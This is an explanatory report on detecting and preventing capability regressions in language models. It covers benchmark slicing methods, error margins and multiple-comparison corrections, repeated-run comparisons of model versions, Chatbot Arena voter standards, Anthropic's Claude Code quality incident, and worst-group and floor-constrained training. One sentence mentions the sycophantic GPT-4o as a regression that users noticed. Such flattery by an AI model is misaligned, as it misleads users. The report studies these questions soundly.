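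On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about trigonometry in geometry. EvalTree found groups of questions with lower scores than the groups found by two earlier methods. When Zeng and colleagues created synthetic results with known weaknesses, EvalTree usually identified those weaknesses more accurately. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, the earlier methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use.

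The weak groups were also useful for training. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on artificial questions aimed at its weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of general mathematics questions.

EvalTree, however, identifies weaknesses rather than losses. With a threshold of 60%, it would report a skill that stayed at 40% before and after training, but not one that fell from 95% to 75%. Developers can find such losses by scoring the model from before and after training on the same tree and comparing the scores group by group. The tree depends only on the questions and reference solutions, so the groups are the same for both versions.

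A low score may also reflect a fault in the evaluation. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena and found a group of prompts about sensitive communication on which two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that provided it over models that refused. A model that learned to refuse such requests would lose rating points in this group without becoming less capable.

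Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups they test, so some of the weaknesses they report may be due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) cautions against treating every plausible error pattern as a reportable finding.

### Slices chosen by how models behave

EvalTree groups questions by what they appear to require, but a failure may depend on something else, such as the size of the numbers in a question. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models' scores as well as the questions' content to choose the groups. At each branch of its tree, a language model is given the questions and reference answers, but no model's results, and proposes ten ways to divide the questions. TIDE then keeps the division that best separates success from failure, while avoiding very uneven groups.

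For a single model, it measures this by how much the variance of the scores falls. Let $V(B)$ be the variance of the scores on a set of questions $B$, and let $w_k$ be the share of those questions in group $B_k$. The gain from a division is

$$V(B) - \sum_k w_k V(B_k) .$$

If a model solves half of 200 questions, the variance is 0.25. Dividing the questions by topic into two groups of 100, each with 50% solved, leaves the variance at 0.25, so the gain is zero. Dividing them by the size of the numbers they contain might give one group with 90% solved and another with 10%. The variance within each group would then be 0.09 and the gain 0.16, so the method would select this division. With several models, the formula also favours groups in which the models' average scores differ more.

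Chen and colleagues built each tree from half of 3,000 questions and tested it on the other half. They measured how far accuracy on the weak groups fell below overall accuracy. They also measured the consistency of the groups' order of weakness on the new questions, where 1 means the order was identical.

| Test and model | EvalTree: gap | EvalTree: consistency | TIDE: gap | TIDE: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
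| BBH, GPT-5.4 | 22.5 points | 0.29 | 32.6 points | 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 | 2.9 points | 0.21 | 5.6 points | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 points | 0.10 | 1.4 points | 0.90 |

TIDE is usually better on both measures, but its small gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception. Its high consistency probably doesn't depend much on using models' scores. When the researchers chose at random among the proposed divisions, consistency was still 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the full method, but the average gap fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. Using the scores therefore helps find weaker groups, while the consistency may come from keeping the groups large.

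GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points in overall accuracy on DROP, a test of reading passages and calculating from them. GPT-5.4 was better at finding people and places in the text but worse at basic arithmetic and counting touchdowns, and its accuracy on calculations with large numbers was 41.2 points lower.

The large-number result is a good reason to test GPT-5.4 on more such questions, but it may be based on very few questions. Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 100 questions per group when building the trees, yet several of the published percentages match fractions with small denominators. For example, 41.2% is 7/17, and another fall in the same comparison, 11.8%, is 2/17. If the group had only 17 questions, the 41.2-point fall would be seven answers. It was also the largest difference in the comparison, so luck is more likely to have exaggerated it.

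The method needs many calls to a language model, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on English questions with a single reply, not on long conversations or on agents that carry out tasks. Like EvalTree, the method can only rearrange questions that are already in the benchmark.

### Slices found by search

Searching for failures can turn up inputs that no existing test contains. The adversary that beat KataGo and the exploiters that trained against AlphaStar did this by learning to find positions or strategies that their opponents handled badly. To search for a language model's failures, evaluators often use another language model that writes questions, checks the answers, and uses the failures to decide what to ask next.

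Individual failures have to be grouped into recurring types before they can define a slice. *ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for these types using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that spends more effort on promising branches. It found a much wider range of failures than fixed benchmarks did.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) shows how a search can refine a vague suspicion. Over 300 rounds, a teacher model asked a small model 18,148 questions about images. The search started from the suspicion that the small model misread numbers in scenes and documents. By the end, it had found more specific errors, such as reading "35%" as "39", inventing digits on licence plates, and misreading the scales of graphs.

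The share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate how often users will see them, because the searcher deliberately returns to places where the model fails. Estimating that rate still requires measuring accuracy on a fair sample of, say, licence plates. A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that there are none, since a longer or differently designed search might find some. The searcher also needs a reliable way to tell whether an answer is wrong.

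To find regressions, developers can reward the searcher for inputs that the old version handles correctly and the new version doesn't. They should also run the search with the two versions swapped. If each version fails on 5% of the inputs that the other solves, a search in only one direction could collect hundreds of examples and make the new version look worse, even though the two are equally accurate.

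### Reporting the results

Developers then have to decide how to report the slices. Here are invented results for ten slices of equal size, before and after further training.

| Slice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92 | 96 | +4 |
| Translation | 90 | 66 | −24 |
| Algebra | 85 | 91 | +6 |
| Summaries | 82 | 86 | +4 |
| Writing code | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Geometry | 70 | 78 | +8 |
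| Debugging | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| Medical questions | 58 | 52 | −6 |
| Legal questions | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Questions in Swahili | 40 | 46 | +6 |

The full table shows that translation got much worse and medical questions slightly worse. Several shorter summaries are meant to draw attention to weak slices. The next table shows each summary for the scores before and after training, and for the ten changes. Here, the 20th percentile means the second-lowest of the ten values.

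| | Before | After | Applied to the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.4 | 73.3 | +1.9 |
| Worst slice | 40 | 46 | −24 |
| 20th percentile | 55 | 52 | −6 |
| Mean of the worst 30% | 51.0 | 52.7 | −8.7 |

Swahili is the worst slice both times, and its score rises from 40 to 46. The mean of the worst 30% also rises, since the gains in Swahili and legal questions outweigh the loss in medical questions. Only the 20th percentile falls, because of the small loss in medical questions. The large loss in translation doesn't affect any of the three measures, because even at 66 translation isn't among the three lowest scores.

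These summaries measure how bad the weakest slices are, which is useful if the goal is acceptable results for every group of users. To detect a loss, developers should apply them to the change in each slice's score. The worst change is −24, and the mean of the worst 30% of changes is −8.7, although the average change is positive.

Each summary has a further weakness. The 20th percentile doesn't reflect how far scores below it fall, so it would still be 52 after training if Swahili had fallen to zero. The worst slice's score would have shown that fall, but it depends on a single slice and on how finely the developers divide the test. Splitting a slice in two can lower the minimum but never raise it, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb. The mean of the worst 30% is steadier because it averages several slices, but a gain in one can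 offset a loss in another.

None of these numbers shows which slice got worse, and neither do the performance profiles used for Atari. A table of slices sorted by change does. If there are too many slices to print, developers can print the largest falls, with the number of questions in each slice, and publish the rest separately. The number of slices that fell is a poor guide to the number of faults. *HiBug2* (2025) found that fixing a model's errors on one slice also improved its performance on overlapping slices, which suggests that the errors shared a cause.

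## How can a real loss be told from noise?

Some of the largest falls in a table of slice scores may be due to chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The questions are also only a sample of those the developers could have asked. So the score on a small slice can drop by several points even if the new version is as good as the old one.

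### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic formulas. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its error from chance. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent questions, it is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The difference between two independent measurements contains the errors of both, and its 95% margin is 1.96 times their combined standard error. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70%, that is

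$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.13 .$$

A fall from 70% to 60% is inside this margin of about 13 points. Smaller losses take many more questions to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, each version would have to answer about 1,400 questions from the slice.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated, which is often false. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported 95% interval contains the true score only about 57% to 76% of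 the time.

### Testing many slices

Suppose a developer tests 50 independent slices and flags any change that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. About half of the false alarms will be apparent gains, but the chance of at least one false loss is still 72%. Algorithms that search for weak slices make the problem worse because they may examine hundreds of slices.

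The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of slices, which sets a threshold of 0.1% for each slice. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real losses. Detecting the fall from 70% to 65% would take about 3,000 questions per slice instead of 1,400.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The developer calculates a p-value for each slice, meaning the probability of a change at least that large if nothing had really changed, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest $k$ for which

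$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and flags the first $k$ slices. Suppose the four smallest p-values among 50 slices are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four thresholds are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the procedure flags three slices. The stricter correction would flag only one, and no correction at all would flag four.

Either correction works only if it covers every slice the developer looked at. A software library described in *evalci* (2026) therefore applies a correction to all comparisons, including those on subsets of a benchmark, before showing any results. Another option is to treat the largest falls as tentative and retest those few slices with new questions.

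### Comparing versions question by question

The 13-point margin assumes that the two measurements are unrelated. If both versions answer the same questions, they usually fail many of the same ones, which makes smaller losses detectable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a form of McNemar's test (1947), which ignores the questions that both versions solve or both fail. Let $b$ be the number that only the old version solves and $c$ the number that only the new one solves. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the chance of at least $b$ heads in $b + c$ tosses.

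Here are two invented results on 100 questions. In both, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

| | Only old version right | Only new version right | Both right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions mostly agree | 12 | 2 | 58 | 28 | 0.6% |
| Successes unrelated | 28 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 9% |

Only the first result is good evidence of a loss, but both have the same scores, so a developer who has only the two averages can't tell them apart.

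Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied the test to compressed language models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. They first reran an unchanged model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 25,282 questions. Although they had turned off random word choice, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong because of rounding errors in the hardware. Running the model on different hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of the answers.

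Flips alone are not evidence of a loss. Two compressed versions of this model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the answers. The flips in the first nearly balanced, so its accuracy stayed the same. The second lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

A pooled test like this can miss a loss confined to one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues therefore also take the largest fall on any benchmark, relative to its standard error, and compare it with the largest falls in simulated coin tosses. One compressed version lost 0.11 points overall, which could easily be chance, but only 1.4% of the simulations produced a largest fall as big as the one observed. This could be a hidden regression, although they tested more than a dozen versions, so one such result may be luck.

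They also say they can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, but their evidence is weaker here because the three tests they ran on that model gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%.

### Running each question many times

Pairing can show that a slice got worse, but finding a regression on a single question requires running that question many times. Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, using four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

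Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times each on two pairs of small open models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. In both pairs, scores appeared to rise on many questions and fall on many others. Cacioli reports that single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes in the Llama pair, and that 25% of the changes they showed were noise.

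These percentages count a difference of two correct answers in ten as a reliable change, which is a lenient threshold. If a model solves a question half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two about half the time even if nothing has changed. Cacioli checked for this by shuffling the version labels. The Llama pair had 270 apparent losses, more than the 229 that chance could plausibly produce, but the Qwen pair had 254, which was below the corresponding 299. The study is therefore modest evidence of item-level losses in Llama 3.1 and inconclusive about Qwen 3.

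### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used more runs and a stricter rule. In July and August 2026, they put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, which produced 135,000 answers. The questions came from three public tests:

- SuperGPQA supplied 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge.
- Omni-MATH supplied 100 hard olympiad problems.
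- IFBench supplied 300 prompts with exact instructions to follow.

All three models ran with the same settings and no limit on answer length, so cut-off answers can't explain the differences, although they could in some of Yang's tests.

For each question and each pair of models, Xu and Wu compared the counts of correct answers using Fisher's exact test. They then adjusted the p-values for multiple comparisons within each test and model pair, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A question counted as reliably improved or regressed only if the change was still significant after this adjustment and was at least 20 percentage points. They called a question practically equivalent if the 95% interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and called the remaining questions inconclusive.

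A fall from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 has a p-value of about 0.1%, so it would normally count as a regression. A fall from 25 to 15 is a drop of 20 percentage points, but its p-value is about 7%, so it would be inconclusive.

They then checked the rule with a permutation test. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from two models, split them at random into two sets of 50, and applied the whole procedure again. They did this 1,000 times. For every test and pair of models, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no questions that counted as changed.

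| Models compared | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
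| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both reliable gains and reliable losses. GPT-5.5 had the largest average gain, 7.3 points on the olympiad problems, yet it became reliably worse at 6.0% of them. That is six problems, or three if the minimum change is raised from 20 points to 25.

These percentages don't estimate how often users would encounter a regression, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They did this because a question that every model always solves can't reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro because results varied enough on only 2 of 30 sampled questions.

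The permutation test accounts only for randomness in a model's answers. Two models trained the same way from different random starting points might also differ on individual questions. Xu and Wu had no such pair to compare, so it isn't clear how many of the losses are specific to the new version's training.

A reliable loss on a few questions also doesn't establish a loss of skill. On the four military science questions in the SuperGPQA sample, accuracy fell from 54.5% with GPT-5.4 to 27.0% with GPT-5.5. Each model gave 200 answers, so randomness in the answers can't plausibly explain the drop. But four questions are too few to conclude that GPT-5.5 knows less about military science.

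### What a single run can detect

Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes, 202 of them losses, counting each question once for each pair of models. When they kept only one randomly chosen answer per model and question, their procedure detected none of these changes, because one answer from each model can never give a significant difference on a single question.

Of the 202 reliable losses, 87 appeared in the single runs as a change from right to wrong, 105 showed no change, and 10 looked like improvements. The single runs had 175 changes from right to wrong in total, so only about half of them were reliable losses. A developer who investigated all 175 would spend much of the time on noise and still miss most of the real regressions.

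Single runs can still reveal a loss across a whole test. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 47 IFBench prompts changed from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives this a p-value of about 0.7%. But the single runs exaggerated the loss, which was 7.3 points in those runs and 3.9 in the full data.

### Strict and loose scoring

The scoring method also affects whether GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have got worse at following instructions. IFBench's strict score checks the answer exactly as written, and its loose score repeats the check after removing certain surface formatting.

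| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the average loss came from formatting. A company whose software reads the model's output should use the strict score, because the software may fail on an extra symbol that a person would hardly notice. The loose score is probably the better guide for someone reading the answers in a chat window.

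These results compare finished products, so none of them can show that reinforcement learning caused a change. More runs would measure the differences more precisely but would not explain them.

### Irrelevant text can change the answers

A loss that persists over 50 runs may still depend on the exact prompt. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually changed little, but some questions became much harder for a model and others much easier.

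Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in a model's accuracy on question $i$ when the made-up words are added. Their measure of instability is the average size of the change, regardless of direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i| .$$

They also report the average fall on the worst-affected 10% of questions. Both measures are above zero even when the extra text has no effect. For instance, if a model solves a question half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 12 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers to the original questions and subtracted it.

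| Model and benchmark | Change in average | Instability | Fall on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

All figures are in percentage points. The last row and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are exceptions to the claim that averages barely move. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

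The affected questions differed from model to model, with almost no correlation between the changes, so developers can't rely on one model's list of fragile questions for the next. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering sharply reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

When two versions of a model are compared, the text surrounding each question should be identical, because a longer system prompt alone could change some answers. Repeating the test with several surrounding texts would show whether the newer version does worse on the question in general or only with one prompt.

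Stability can also be the capability that gets worse. After the later stages of training, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters scored 78.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, up from 58.5%, but its fall on the worst 10% of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. This may be partly because the trained model solves more questions, so its score has further to fall. Zhang and colleagues also tracked an open model, Olmo 3, through training and found that instability rose during imitation of example answers and again during DPO. Both stages come before the model's reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not cause this rise.

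### When users become harder to please

User complaints can point to losses that tests miss, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, but they may also reflect a change in the users' standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, and could choose one answer, call a tie, or say both were bad.

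For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' preferences between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the rise. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations, although the researchers had no record of which other models each person had used.

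Harder questions could account for some of the rise, and the data contain no prompts to check this directly. But the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions are probably not the main cause. The identifiers follow network addresses, so different people can share one. The votes end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising at this rate.

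Developers can correct for changing standards by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. If disapproval rises by 9 points for a new release and by 8 for unchanged models over the same period, only one point remains to explain. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models. Before the correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the monthly trend in votes on other models, the average was 0.19 points.

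Rising standards can also hide improvement. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the typical model of August 2024 would have an expected score of about 78% against the typical model of May 2023.

### The complaints about Claude in 2026

Users can also be right that a product got worse but wrong about the cause. In early 2026, many programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude had declined, especially in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Techzine reported that Stella Laurenzo of AMD had analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply. Other users pointed to falling benchmark results, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that those results came from different sets of tests, and saw only limited differences where the tests overlapped.

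Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details:

- On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug. The program was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
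- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25. This made Claude's coding worse, and the company removed it on 20 April.

The changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights did not change. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have caused these losses, but a user who compared February's Claude Code with April's could easily have blamed a new round of training.

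Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of earlier testing had found no regression from the word limits. It found the regression only when it removed the instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how many questions that one contained, so outsiders can't calculate the chance of a false alarm. But the drop is less likely to be noise because it appeared in both models.

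## Can losses be prevented in training and release decisions?

Developers can try to prevent a loss during training, by changing what the algorithm optimises, or afterwards, by refusing to release a version that does worse on an important slice. Either way, they have to decide how large a loss on one slice to accept for a gain on another.

### Average, worst group and floor

Write $a_i(\theta)$ for the accuracy of model $\theta$ on slice $i$, $w_i$ for that slice's share of the tasks, and $\theta_0$ for the current model. Ordinary training maximises the average:

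$$\max_\theta \sum_i w_i \, a_i(\theta) .$$

Worst-group training maximises accuracy on whichever slice has the lowest score:

$$\max_\theta \min_i a_i(\theta) .$$

Floor-constrained training maximises the average but allows slice $i$ to fall by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon_i$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i w_i \, a_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(\theta) \ge a_i(\theta_0) - \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i .$$

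Suppose a developer has three candidates to replace the current model. The figures are percentages, with each slice's share of the tasks in brackets.

| | Coding (60%) | Translation (30%) | Swahili (10%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80 | 75 | 50 | 75.5 | 50 |
| Candidate 1 | 92 | 65 | 48 | 79.5 | 48 |
| Candidate 2 | 78 | 72 | 64 | 74.8 | 64 |
| Candidate 3 | 84 | 75 | 51 | 78.0 | 51 |

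Maximising the average score selects candidate 1, despite its ten-point fall in translation, while maximising the worst group's score selects candidate 2. A floor that lets no slice fall by more than one point rules out both and leaves candidate 3. Raising the tolerance to ten points would make candidate 1 eligible again.

Worst-group training therefore doesn't prevent regressions. Candidate 2 is worse than the current model at coding and translation and has a lower average, but these losses don't affect the objective, which depends only on the lowest score. Worst-group training suits a developer who wants acceptable results for every group. A floor is better for preserving what users already have, although it could leave accuracy in Swahili near 50% indefinitely.

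### Worst-group training in classifiers

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested worst-group training on neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers had placed most waterbirds on water backgrounds, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network could do well on average by using the background, but it would then misclassify those 56 birds and others like them.

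The other tasks were recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men, and deciding how two sentences are related. In the sentence task, words such as "never" usually appeared in contradictions, so a network could rely on them and misjudge pairs that contained them but were not contradictions.

Changing the objective barely helped on two of the three tasks. The networks classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the rarest group, so worst-group training had almost nothing left to improve. Their errors appeared only on new examples. The researchers then limited how closely the networks could fit the training data, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early.

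| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With these limits, accuracy on the worst group was 12 to 46 points higher than for the ordinary networks in the table, which had standard settings, and average accuracy was about one point lower. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the two objectives under equally strict limits, which makes the gain look larger. With early stopping, the gap in worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures was 79 points, mostly because this cut the ordinary network's accuracy on that group from 60.0% to 6.7%.

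Small groups remained difficult. In one worst-group network for the bird pictures, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. A group of 56 examples would get ten times the adjustment of a group of 5,600, so training would prioritize the smaller group more.

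This is good evidence that a neglected group can gain a lot with little loss in average performance. But the method requires a group label for every training example, and these networks were classifiers learning from fixed answers. The results are weak evidence about how much worst-group training would reduce average performance in reinforcement learning.

### Worst-group training with human preferences

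Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-group objective to RLHF. They first proved that one reward model can't represent groups with different preferences. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the raters, pooled training learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by those shares. The distance between the learned reward's parameters and the group's own is at least proportional to

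$$\epsilon_u (1 - \eta_u) ,$$

where $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. For two equally distinctive groups, this minimum distance is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the raters as for one with 90%.

In an experiment with film reviews, most raters preferred positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority preferred concise text and didn't care whether it was positive. A language model trained on the pooled preferences wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. The model could have satisfied both groups by writing concise, positive text. It would be a harder test if one group disliked what the other wanted.

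Their method learns a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group, alternating between estimating which preferences belong to which group and fitting the reward models. It then trains the policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the earlier example of recipes and allergy warnings, this could preserve the warnings if the algorithm identified the raters with allergies as a group.

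Chakraborty and colleagues report better results than existing methods on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) extends the idea to methods that learn directly from preferences, using a weighted version of DPO's update. (It shares its initials with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO but is a different method.)

*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models takes substantial resources. The paper proposes a less resource-intensive alternative, so the researchers had a reason to stress these drawbacks, but it is hard to dispute that training a reward model for every group requires extra resources.

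Identifying the worst-off group is also harder with rewards than with accuracy. Reward models learn from comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 3 to every reward in one group would leave the predicted choices in that group unchanged but could turn it from the worst off into the best off. Developers can remove this ambiguity by measuring each group's reward relative to the reward for the current model's answers. The objective then maximises the smallest improvement, which also makes it better at preventing regressions.

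### What does a floor on every problem cost?

Liu's main theorem implies that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, a model can't improve its average without getting worse somewhere. Liu also calculates how much of the gain a floor would remove. The floor requires success on each problem to stay above a fraction $\gamma$ of its starting value:

$$p_x(w) \ge \gamma \, p_x(w_0) \quad \text{for every problem } x .$$

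In the earlier example, strategy A solves problems 1 to 3, strategy B solves only problem 4, and the policy starts with a 50/50 mix of the two. Its best possible result under each floor is as follows.

| Floor $\gamma$ | Probability of B | Average, one try | Problem 4, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
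| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

When $\gamma = 1$, the policy may not get worse on any problem, and the whole first-try gain disappears. If users can check several answers, a floor of 0.5 is a much better compromise, since it keeps half of the possible gain and the policy still solves problem 4 within ten tries 94% of the time.

Real models may escape this trade-off, for instance by choosing a method to suit each problem or by getting better at the methods. A floor is most useful when a model could improve without losses but ordinary training would still cause one. Liu's example has two specialists and a near-generalist, with starting probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Unconstrained training lowers success on problem 1. A full floor on every problem would limit the near-generalist's probability to 35%, but the average could still rise from 81.7% to 86.1%.

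Developers would also usually set floors on slices rather than on single problems. Suppose problems 1 and 2 form one slice and problems 3 and 4 another. In the second slice, any shift from B to A raises success on problem 3 as much as it lowers success on problem 4. The slice's average stays at 0.50, so a full floor on both slices would let the policy drop B entirely. Floors on slices preserve more of the gain than floors on problems because they allow losses within a slice.

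Limited evidence suggests that a better training method can reduce the trade-off. In results that Liu transcribes from Zhou's paper, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO scored 14.9 points above its base model on Omni-MATH with one try but 0.8 points below it with 256. Adding a diversity bonus raised the model's score above both ordinary GRPO and the base model at every number of tries tested. Liu attributes this to ordinary GRPO concentrating more than necessary on a few strategies, which reduced coverage without achieving the best possible first-try accuracy.

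### Lin's comparison of three controls

Lin tested ways to keep a model from getting worse during training. Lin trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems, in ten rounds of up to 20 updates each. The basic algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Scores typically rose during a round and then dropped before it ended.

Lin compared three remedies:

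- A gate between rounds compared the score at the end of a round with the best score during it. After a large drop, the gate shortened the next round or rejected the current settings. It continued from the best saved version of the model.
- Early stopping set the length of each round to three updates more than the previous round had taken to reach its peak, within fixed limits. It also continued from the best saved version.
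- GRPO replaced REINFORCE as the update rule.

The table gives the average first-try accuracy at the end of all ten rounds.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with the gate | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
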